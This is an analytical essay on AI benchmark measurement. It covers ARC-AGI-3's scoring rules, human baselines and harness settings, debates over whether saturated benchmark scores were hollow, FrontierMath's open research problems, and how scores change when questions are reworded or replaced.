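The game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 25%, although the model finished two of the three levels. Perfect play on those two levels would have earned 3/6, or 50%, the maximum without finishing the third. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

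A model can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, to make up for a poor one elsewhere. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the maximum at 115%. (The formula in the technical paper squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%, but the paper's own text also gives 115%.)

The rule makes low scores even lower. A model that finished every level of every game with five times the human number of actions would score 4%. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one public game after correctly working out that the pieces moved as mirror images, and scored 0.15% for the game. A model that scores below 1% may therefore still have made sense of at least one game in a hundred. The foundation is strict because a model pressing keys at random will sometimes find a solution by chance, and squaring the ratio gives such a solution almost no credit.

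### Which humans score 100%

Descriptions of the human baseline differ because the foundation changed it. At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best player. On 14 April it became the median player because one lucky early choice could decide who came second, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The current rule takes the "upper median" of only the people who completed the level, so if four people complete it, the baseline is the third-place player.

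So 100% means playing every level as efficiently as a typical person who finished it, not a typical person who tried it. The foundation bases its slogan that humans score 100% on the fact that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished all its levels. In its figures for the public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a complete solution. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

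These figures are consistent with OpenAI's estimate, from the same logs, that the average tester would score 48%. The average is a little above the completion rate because players who gave up still earn credit for the levels they cleared. Both numbers are sound, but 48% is the better one for comparing a model with an ordinary person. The baseline also gets stricter in the later levels, which carry the most weight, because weaker players drop out and the median then comes from the stronger ones.

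The average may understate what people can do when they try hard. Testers received a fixed fee for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game solved, so they had reason to abandon a hard game for an easier one. The foundation excluded people who rushed through the games, but milder cases probably remain in the data.

The forum user momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between "100%" and "below 1%" basically p-hacking, meaning that the foundation chose its measure to get the result it wanted. The criticism has some merit, because the foundation kept only games that at least two people finished, which guaranteed in advance that people could solve every game. The same was true of the older puzzles. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which online workers averaged 64% on a public set of ARC puzzles, although 99% of the puzzles were solved by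 at least one worker in ten. But replacing 100% with 48% would have made little difference in March, when the best model scored half a percent.

### The dispute over the harness

At first the foundation treated the low scores as evidence of what models couldn't do. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and found three common failures. Models noticed what a key did but didn't turn this into a theory of the game. They mistook the game for a familiar one such as Tetris or Breakout. They also cleared a level without learning from it, so a false theory that happened to work on level 1 ruined their play on level 2.

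In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered another explanation for failures like these. The company had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored 7.8%, so its researchers examined the harness. After every move, the official harness kept the model's visible reply but discarded its private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 frames, and a game can run to several hundred.

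OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history where the official harness would cut it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced a sixth as much output. This left it ten points below the average tester.

Memory loss would explain some of the failures the foundation described better than it would explain others. GPT-5.5 repeatedly tried to work out what kind of game it was playing, which would be expected if it had lost its earlier answer. Opus 4.7 settled on a wrong theory and stuck to it, which looks more like poor judgement than memory loss.

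The foundation had chosen a minimal harness on purpose, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives its reasons:

- The benchmark should measure the model's intelligence, and a harness can contain a good deal of its designer's. To make the point, the foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.
- A person who walks into the testing centre gets no briefing and no tools. A general intelligence shouldn't need them either.
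- Every model should face the same conditions, or the scores can't be compared.
- Gains from a special harness may not carry over to other games. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model search its own history with Python code, after studying three public games. On a variant of another game it took Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1%. On yet another, the score stayed at 0.0%.

These are good reasons to exclude a harness tailored to the games. They are weaker reasons to exclude OpenAI's settings, which contain no knowledge about the games and are open to any developer who uses the company's models. Chollet accepted the distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out setups "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and allowing general settings that all customers can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" if each company brings its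 own, but thought it acceptable as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost. The article's headline comparison doesn't work because the two scores come from different sets of games. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the official private set. Under the standard harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private set.

In September the foundation tested OpenAI's next flagship both ways on the private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

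| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, the model needed little thinking before each move. Without that memory, extra thinking made up for part of the loss but cost more. The best standard run cost $26,098, compared with $18,817 for the best run with OpenAI's settings. Oddly, under the standard harness the model scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

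The foundation now publishes both scores, so readers have to check which one they are looking at. It says that one compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the other measures how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it. It still believes that a future AGI should solve the games under the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated jump from 7.8% to 99.9% mixes the two scores, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. The like-for-like jump is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

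The main official scores on the private games since launch are below. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation announced on 4 December.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Maker's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
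| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### How much of the reset came from the set-up

Nobody seems to have rerun the models of March 2026 on the private games with their memory intact, so there is no direct answer. Later models' results on the public games give some idea. Sol scored 13.3% under the standard harness, and OpenAI's settings added 25 points. That closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score and 72% of the gap to the average tester's 48%. For GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, the settings closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

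The share thus depends on the model as well as on the comparison. Keeping its earlier reasoning helps a model more when that reasoning is good, and GPT-5.5 probably reasoned less well about the games than Sol did. If the settings had tripled GPT-5.5's score, as they did Sol's, it would have scored about 1.3%. If they had added the same 25 points, it would have scored about 25%. OpenAI published no test of GPT-5.5 with these settings, so its score could be anywhere in that range.

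The Duke result shows that the effect of the set-up varies widely between games. In one game, Opus 4.6 went from zero to near-human efficiency once it could search its own history, so almost all of its failure there came from the set-up. In the other, the failure had a different cause. Later tailored harnesses did better across games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Opus 5 with little more than a log file and basic programming tools.

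Those scores overstate the models' ability, because they come from the 25 easier games that anyone can study, and Zeng and colleagues reran games with low scores and kept the better result. Even so, the scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that these models couldn't explore a game, form a theory and plan. The models seem to have had much of that ability but couldn't use it over hundreds of moves without somewhere to keep their findings. People have that kind of memory built in, so it is reasonable to call its absence a deficiency. But it is a much more specific deficiency than a lack of fluid intelligence, and engineers could fix part of it with two settings.

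The best score under the standard harness has risen from 0.50% to 81.2% while that harness has stayed minimal, so changes in the models closed most of the original shortfall. Those changes no doubt include better notes to themselves. GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand of its own, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned to make next. Some of the gain may also come from training on similar games, as the foundation suspects happened with the earlier puzzles, though the private games are meant to make that less useful.

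### What the foundation plans to test next

The foundation had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, needing many more actions even in games it could solve. It now says that this holds for brute-force methods but not for the best models, which play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. With its memory intact, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 52% fewer actions on average. The residual gap on this kind of game lasted less than six months.

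Scores on the older puzzles have also risen sharply, even for systems that run offline without a commercial model. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and that three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. In the separate competition on ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The same group had won a preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58% on a different set of games.

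The foundation does not conclude that AGI has arrived, and its stated reason is that the games' fixed rules and definite goals leave out much of the complexity of the real world. This is consistent with Chollet's criterion if someone can still design a test that ordinary people find easy, but that seems to be getting harder. People solved the original puzzles in half a minute and their successors in five minutes, and most of their attempts at the public games ended without a complete solution. Interactive games naturally take longer, but one would also expect this trend if the gap between people and machines were closing and designers had to set tests closer to the limits of what untrained people can do.

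ARC-AGI-4, planned for the first quarter of 2027, is meant to measure what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. In September the foundation was also considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Ordinary people invent things, such as games for bored children and ways around a broken tool. A test of that kind of invention would fit the series, but one that demanded original science would not, because most people would fail it too. The rule for admitting tasks will therefore matter more than the scores. If two out of ten members of the public must still be able to solve each task, a low score will again indicate something that people have and machines lack. If the tasks are for specialists, a low score will show only that models trail a few unusually inventive people, and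 the foundation will have moved much closer to Shipper's position.

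## Two opposed readings: the old score was hollow, or the trend is real

Shipper and the ARC Prize Foundation focus mainly on what models still get wrong after a reset. An older dispute is about what the high score before the reset meant. Critics of benchmarks argue that if a small change makes a score fall sharply, the score measured skill at that test and never the broader ability it was supposed to measure. Many people who build benchmarks reply that models have also improved on the replacement tests. They see these repeated gains as evidence of real progress, and think a reset only changes the starting point for measuring it.

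### The case that the old score was hollow

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) criticises tests of "language understanding" or "visual understanding". Any set of questions is "inherently specific, finite and contextual", while these abilities have no clear limits. The paper compares such tests to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The puppet Grover thinks he has seen it all, then finds a door labelled "Everything Else", which leads outside. Adding questions makes a test broader, but most of the ability remains untested.

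Such tests lack construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Someone who designs a driving test can check it against accident records, but nobody has a comparable record for "reasoning" because people don't agree on what would count. According to *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024), part of the problem is that many benchmarks began as exams for people or as tests for one narrow engineering problem, and researchers later took the scores as evidence of a broad ability. The paper argues that these tests can't characterise broader capabilities, even in combination.

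To find out how common the problem is, Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for *Measuring What Matters* (2025). The reviewers found recurring weaknesses in the abilities, tasks and scoring rules the makers had chosen, which undermine the conclusions people draw from the scores. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, applies the criticism to professional work. It argues that a high mark on the bar exam shows little about a model's ability to practise law, and that the easier work is to measure, the less it tends to resemble what professionals do.

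The bar exam works fairly well for people because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who remembers a lot of law can usually also reason about a client's problem. These abilities may not go together in a model. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on a Mensa Norway IQ test, which would put a person in roughly the top 1%. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, consider such results comically inflated and blame the weight that IQ tests give to knowledge and speed, at which models are superhuman. They are more hopeful than Raji and colleagues, because they think a good test of intelligence is possible. Their own attempt is Starburst, a game in which the player works out the physics of a fictional universe from its night sky. It takes people 5 to 50 hours, so there is very little human data on it, a serious weakness by their own standards.

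*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that we can't infer general intelligence from right answers, because something much narrower might also produce them. Taken strictly, this would rule out every school exam too. Right answers are evidence of an ability to the extent that other explanations are unlikely, so the critics' case depends on how easily a model can get them without that ability. The paper makes an exception for benchmarks whose task is itself the goal, such as reading X-rays.

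### How a score can outrun the ability without cheating

Training a model on a test's own questions would be cheating, but a developer can inflate a score without doing that. Take an invented company that trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best score on a reasoning benchmark. Each version's score depends partly on reasoning that would help anywhere, and partly on habits that help only on this benchmark, such as a feel for how its questions usually go. Suppose the two vary independently between versions, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the twenty will then beat the average version by about 5.3 points, and only half of that lead will carry over to a different reasoning test of the same difficulty. In general the share that carries over is

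*g*² / (*g*² + *t*²)

where *g* is the spread in general reasoning and *t* the spread in test-specific habits. Nobody in this example has looked at a test question or done anything improper.

Practice on similar exercises widens the gap, as the ARC Prize Foundation suspects happened with its grid puzzles. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, points out that this can happen even with a secret benchmark, because it is hard to think of a truly original kind of test and a company may have bought similar exercises. The resulting skill is real but limited to one kind of exercise. A small change to the test then removes whatever the practice added to the score, and researchers try to measure how much that was by altering the questions.

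However, a fall in scores on a new test is weaker evidence than it looks that the old score was hollow. Benchmark makers usually select tasks that current models fail, so scores start low whatever the old test measured. Some of those failures will be quirks that developers soon fix, so the selection exaggerates the recovery as well as the fall. To show that an old score was hollow, critics need a new test that requires the same ability at the same difficulty. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* concedes that claims of generality are "hard to conclusively disprove".

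### The case that the trend is real

Burnham describes the present as almost a golden age of benchmarking, and he has seen the current alarm before. Around the time of GPT-4, models suddenly mastered a batch of tests of language and simple question answering. They mastered several mathematics tests when the first reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and coding agents have since caused a third wave. Each time, people had to be cleverer about finding hard tasks, and models then began to improve on the new ones. Some tests outlast a wave, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023 that took about two years to saturate even though its makers had not foreseen reasoning models.

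If scores reflected only skill at particular tests, a model's success on one test would predict little about its success on an unrelated one. Burnham suggests checking this with two hidden benchmarks, perhaps dull office work and video games, to see whether models improve on both together. His colleague Tom Adamczewski doubts that a new video game would show much about how a model would do as an office temp. Burnham accepts that the result would be ambiguous anyway, because a company might have trained for both.

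A less formal version of this check has been under way since May 2026, when Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declared the old recipe for reasoning tests obsolete. The recipe was a text-only task that is easy to grade and that human experts can do, better than any model, within several hours. Epoch recommended giving up at least one of these features, which leaves four ways to go:

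- Add images. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models at which step of the manual each part first came in. Top models scored about 40%. By October models had become much better at spotting mistakes in furniture assembly, a related task, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.
- Make the tasks longer. Epoch suggested strategy games, on which it thought the existing evidence was poor. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the card-based game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.
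- Accept work that is hard to grade, and borrow the people who already judge it. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the criteria they used for the students'.
- Set problems that human experts cannot solve.

Progress was quick in the first two areas, which have little in common with each other or with science questions. This is the kind of evidence that would support the second reading, that the trend is real, although targeted practice may also have improved results on the games.

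Adamczewski's own benchmark, MirrorCode, avoids some of the confusion about what changed between tests. A model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation, and can run the original any number of times but cannot see its code. The programs range from about ten lines to potentially tens of millions, so the benchmark can keep getting harder without changing the format. Adamczewski had expected it to be very hard, yet models had mastered many of the early tasks before he released it. They could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guesses would take an unaided engineer several weeks, but had not yet finished one of roughly 100,000. He says the results only show what models can do when given an exact specification.

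Adamczewski also has some sympathy with the critics. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer half of GPQA's questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than followed, and he expects more surprises like this. Burnham responds that people expected too much of a high score, which shows only that a model can do tasks like those in the benchmark.

Raji and colleagues could accept nearly all of Burnham's modest claim, which narrows the dispute to whether many modest claims add up to a general one. Epoch thinks they do to some extent, and combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this index in November, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* is above the earlier trend. Averaging cancels the peculiarities of individual tests but not a weakness they all share, so if nearly every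 test is self-contained and clearly specified, the index mostly measures performance on that kind of task. When Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, it concluded that they could "not yet" automate the organisation. The trend can therefore be real while a label such as "PhD-level" remains misleading.

Saturation worries safety researchers for a different reason. They often want an upper limit, meaning a test that a model fails and that therefore shows it can't yet do something dangerous. METR, which estimates the length of task a model can complete, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, but the upper end of the 95% range was 60 hours because the model failed so few of METR's tasks. For one of its own safety thresholds, Anthropic resorted to asking 16 of its researchers whether the model could replace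 a junior colleague, and they said it couldn't. In a METR update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as both rising fast and getting harder to measure. Neither reading solves this problem, because the trend reading implies that any new upper limit will also be temporary, and a test that fails to measure the ability in its name can't rule that ability out.

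### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch's fourth suggestion comes closest to a test that stays useful after models catch up with people. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the January 2026 launch announcement for a set called Open Problems, presents 14 questions from research mathematics that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The contributors rated how much each solution would matter, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", and guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of success. Their guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten years.

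Some answers are much easier to check than to find, so a program can grade solutions to problems that nobody has solved. One problem added in February asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. There are 2 to the power of 446,224 ways to fill the grid, so nobody can try them all, but a program can check a proposed grid by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. Other problems ask for a method that works for every whole number. The program tests the method on large numbers for which nobody has an answer, and success is strong evidence of a general solution, though not a proof.

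The makers of an ordinary benchmark know the answers, so a perfect score shows at most that a model has caught up with them. Nobody had solved the problems in Open Problems when they were added, so any solution goes beyond what people had managed. Human ability therefore doesn't limit the score, but a perfect score may still be impossible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the problems can't be solved as stated, because the required object doesn't exist or is too large to check. Nobody knows which problems these are, but in a set of 50 there would be at least 5 and probably fewer than 20.

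Epoch also retires each problem once it is solved, because later models could look up the published answer. For the same reason, it gives no percentage scores for individual models. The set can show that AI has solved a problem of a given importance, but it cannot be used to rank two models released a year apart.

In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think showed little promise, often trying brute optimisation where a new idea was probably necessary, or recognising the problem as unsolved and giving up. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first AI solution, on a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian considered the result publishable in a specialist journal.

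In July Epoch expanded the set to 50 problems and removed Brian's because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. It had already dropped another in March on similar grounds, after an AI had produced a solution. The removals may well be honest corrections, but they weaken the claim that the makers settled each problem's importance in advance. Thomas Bloom, one of the three mathematicians on the editorial board, openly acknowledges how much depends on taste, and in *About FrontierMath* he expects every mathematician to wonder why some of the problems are there.

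Deciding who solved a problem has also been difficult. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026), the benchmark's public log, records two cases from August. Epoch credited people with finding a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M₂₃, a problem in the "major advance" tier, because they could not separate the AI's reasoning from their own. A day later it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Claude had found. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for results in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and applied it to several problems. It advised anyone who needs to classify every solution as either human or AI to count these as AI. The earlier rule had counted them as human, so the change in grading alone raised AI's total.

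One of the problems amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture is that any smooth shape that can be continuously deformed into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved it on 4 December, with a computer-checked proof of the main result. Eleven months earlier, the best public models often gave up on problems from this set.

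One of the critics' objections does not apply to open problems. Solving the problem is itself the goal, so nobody has to infer a hidden ability from a proxy, and a mathematician who wanted the Hadamard matrix now has it. The objection does apply when someone concludes that AI is good at mathematics in general. Epoch warned at the launch that AI might be unusually suited to problems whose answers a program can check. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) gives evidence against a narrow version of that worry. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in papers, and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Explicit counterexamples, which are typically the easiest results to check, made up a fifth of AI's solutions in the top 300, compared with a quarter of people's solutions over the past decade. AI's success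 in mathematics is therefore not confined to finding objects. Whether it extends to fields where proof doesn't settle arguments is a separate question.

A list of successes should also come with the number of problems tried, as Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) emphasises. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems tried. The number of theorems is extraordinary, but the success rate is still low.

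*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on a set of problems fixed in advance, 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were all still open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof that a computer can verify. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other models solved none. Yet by 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Money may not explain much of the difference, because Leech and colleagues put the cost of that release at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had used a model that it hadn't released. The low scores on this new test were a poor guide to what AI could do a few weeks later, even though the test used problems that humans had not solved.

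### Four questions that divide the views

Critics and believers in the trend can agree on most of these results, as can Shipper and the ARC Prize Foundation. They expect different things from the next reset, and evidence on four questions could change their minds.

1. How far do scores fall? If old scores were hollow, they should drop sharply even when a change leaves the difficulty alone. If the trend is real, large drops should occur only when the new task is harder. The foundation expects them where a task requires an ability that models lack, and Shipper wherever people stop making some of the decisions for the model.
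2. Can anyone compare scores across a reset? Two climbs from 0 to 90% make one long climb only if the second test starts above the level at which the first ended. Without a common scale, they could equally be two separate skills of similar difficulty.
3. How long does a reset last? Shipper's argument survives any finite delay, but the experts he wants to reassure need a long one. The foundation expects that designers will eventually be unable to produce another gap. A quick recovery fits the trend reading, and it also fits the critics' suspicion that companies train for each new test, so speed alone can't decide between those two.
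4. Can framing be tested? Shipper's claim is about the person who chooses the problem, whereas a benchmark normally makes that choice before the model starts. If researchers can score the choice itself, the human lead becomes one more thing to measure. If they can't, neither high scores nor low ones will settle whether people still have it.

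## How far do scores fall when the wording or the task changes?

A score can fall after a test changes even if the model answers each question as well as before. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right. If a new version of the test joins the questions in random pairs and gives credit only when both answers are correct, the score drops to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. A drop suggests shallow understanding or a missing ability only if it is larger than the change in scoring would produce by itself.

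### Pairs of questions and extra answers

Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, deliberately lowered scores in this way to get more use out of old multiple-choice tests. They used GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), and WMDP-bio, the biology part of a test of dangerous knowledge. The model saw two questions at once and had to reply with only a two-digit number, one digit per question.

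If credit requires both answers, a model that scores *p* on single questions should score *p*² on pairs, losing a fraction 1 − *p* of its score. The leading models would therefore lose 10–20% on WMDP-bio, where they scored 80–90%, and 30–60% on GPQA, where they scored 40–70%. Ivanov and Volkov had expected pairing to make no difference, and they took the large drops as a sign of brittle recall. Squaring alone may explain part of the pattern they describe. Smaller models tended to lose more than larger ones, as any model with a low *p* would. GPT-4o mini kept only a third of its correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a larger loss than squaring would produce unless its original score was also about a third.

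The comparison of two ways to lay out the pairs is better evidence of a real effect. It scored each question separately, which removes the squaring, and both layouts still produced large drops. Training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on paired questions about chemical weapons recovered part of the loss. Some of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar format and is weak evidence of what the models know.

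Extra answer options have their own arithmetic. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among *m* options, it scores

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

By this formula, a model that scores 85% with four options knows 80% of the answers. It should score 82% with ten options and just under 81% with 26, relative losses of about 3.5% and 5%. Ivanov and Volkov measured losses of 9–13% and 11–17%. The options they added were names of cities. One question asked which body cavity contains the pituitary gland and offered Kyoto and Minsk alongside the cranial and spinal cavities. Even someone who had to guess would ignore the cities, so the expected loss is close to zero and the discrepancy is larger than the formula implies. The models were worse at picking an answer from a longer list, even when the added options were absurd.

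The researchers combined both changes in a version of MMLU with paired questions and ten options, and were surprised that large models scored within about five points of their MMLU-Pro scores. For GPT-4o, arithmetic alone would give much the same result. Its 87.4% on MMLU becomes 84.9% with ten options, and squaring that for the paired questions gives 72%, close to its actual MMLU-Pro score of 72.6%. For the slightly weaker GPT-4 Turbo, the same calculation gives 70%, but its MMLU-Pro score was 63.7%. The two models are therefore nine points apart on MMLU-Pro's harder questions, compared with two points by arithmetic. If a reset lowers scores only through this arithmetic, it leaves more room for scores to rise but gives no more information about which model is better.

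### Shorter requests to coding agents

The rewording Shipper has in mind gives the model fewer hints. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this in software work. It compared 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, developers said only what was broken or what to build, sometimes with a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark statements contained so little information.

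They then shortened and reworded the text of 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, keeping the same underlying job and reference fix. An earlier study, *Saving SWE-Bench*, had also turned benchmark tasks into user-style requests. But Kim and colleagues point out that it changed several properties of the text at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones mattered.

Across seven models, the average success rate fell from 46.8% to 40.4%, and every model lost between 4 and 8 points. The drop was about 9 points for bug fixes and under 4 for new features. The researchers also put back one kind of information at a time. Stating what the software should do instead raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, and giving the reason for wanting a feature raised success on new features by up to 7. Steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference.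 Casual phrasing had small effects that varied from model to model.

A loss of six points is much smaller than Shipper's drop to "close to zero". The cases differ because a short bug report still names the bug that the tests check, whereas his vaguer prompt would omit the rewrite that the graders look for. Still, the result suggests that ordinary vagueness reduces a coding agent's successes by about a seventh. That estimate may be high, since Kim and colleagues used only tasks whose original text contained every kind of information in their scheme, so those tasks had the most information to remove.

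A developer given a vague request would normally ask a question. In SWE-bench, the model gets one message and cannot ask anything, so the scores don't show whether it would have asked or guessed. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) studies agents that can interact with the user, using full and vague versions of the same SWE-bench Verified reports.

### Three replacements for saturated tests

Scores tend to fall further when researchers replace the task itself. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026), a survey of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used, observes that scores often drop significantly on a harder new test. Its authors suspect that high scores may reflect a test's design and prior exposure more than mastery of reasoning. This explanation holds to very different degrees in three well-documented cases.

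| Replacement | System | Old score | New score | Score with no skill, new test | People, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 to SQuAD 2.0 | DocQA + ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 | 48.9 | 91.2, 89.5 |
| SWAG to HellaSwag | BERT-Large | 86.7 | 47.3 | 25 | 88, 95.6 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 87.4 | 72.6 | about 10 | – |

SQuAD is a reading test in which a system must find the answer to a question in a paragraph, with partial credit for words that overlap with the correct answer. In version 1.1, the paragraph always contained the answer. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) had crowdworkers write 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer, each with a tempting wrong answer in the text. One question asks for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty, which the paragraph mentions but does not name, and the tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle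 Protection Act.

In the old version, every question had an answer, whereas the new one also required the system to detect when there was none. That requirement alone did not cause the fall, since the same kind of system scored 89.6 when the researchers used unanswerable questions that a program had made by swapping names and words. The fall came from plausible wrong answers in the text, which about half of all wrong replies to the unanswerable questions matched exactly. The system had apparently been choosing the phrase that best fitted the question, which works only when an answer is sure to exist. The same proportion of people's wrong replies matched these plausible answers, but people made far fewer mistakes overall.

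SWAG and HellaSwag ask which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday event. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) first investigated why BERT, Google's 2018 language model, did so well on SWAG. When they showed BERT only the endings, without the description, it still picked the right one 74.8% of the time. When they also shuffled the words inside each ending, it scored 60.4%. A language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had learned to recognise their style. This is better evidence that the SWAG score overstated BERT's ability than any fall on a new test could be, because it comes from SWAG itself.

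To build HellaSwag, the team used a better text generator, repeatedly replaced the wrong endings that BERT could spot, and had people remove any that sounded realistic. BERT was bound to do badly as a result, but an older system that played no part in the filtering also fell, from 59% to 33.3%, while people's scores rose. This suggests the new endings were harder for reasons beyond BERT's quirks. Of the replacements in the table, this one fits the ARC Prize Foundation's view best. Zellers and colleagues also proposed a stopping rule much like the one Chollet proposed that year, under which the task counts as solved only when nobody can carry out another round of this process.

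The fall in scores from MMLU to MMLU-Pro is harder to attribute because several things changed at once. To build MMLU-Pro, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) discarded 5,886 questions that more than half of a group of eight small models had answered correctly. They also added harder science and mathematics problems, raised the number of options from four to ten, and had experts remove errors. Discarding easy questions lowers the average score without making any question harder. Suppose the discarded questions made up 40% of the old test and GPT-4o had got 99% of them right. It would then score about 80% on the remaining questions, and about 76% once they had ten options. It actually scored 72.6%, so on these assumptions, discarding easy questions and adding options account for most of the 15-point fall.

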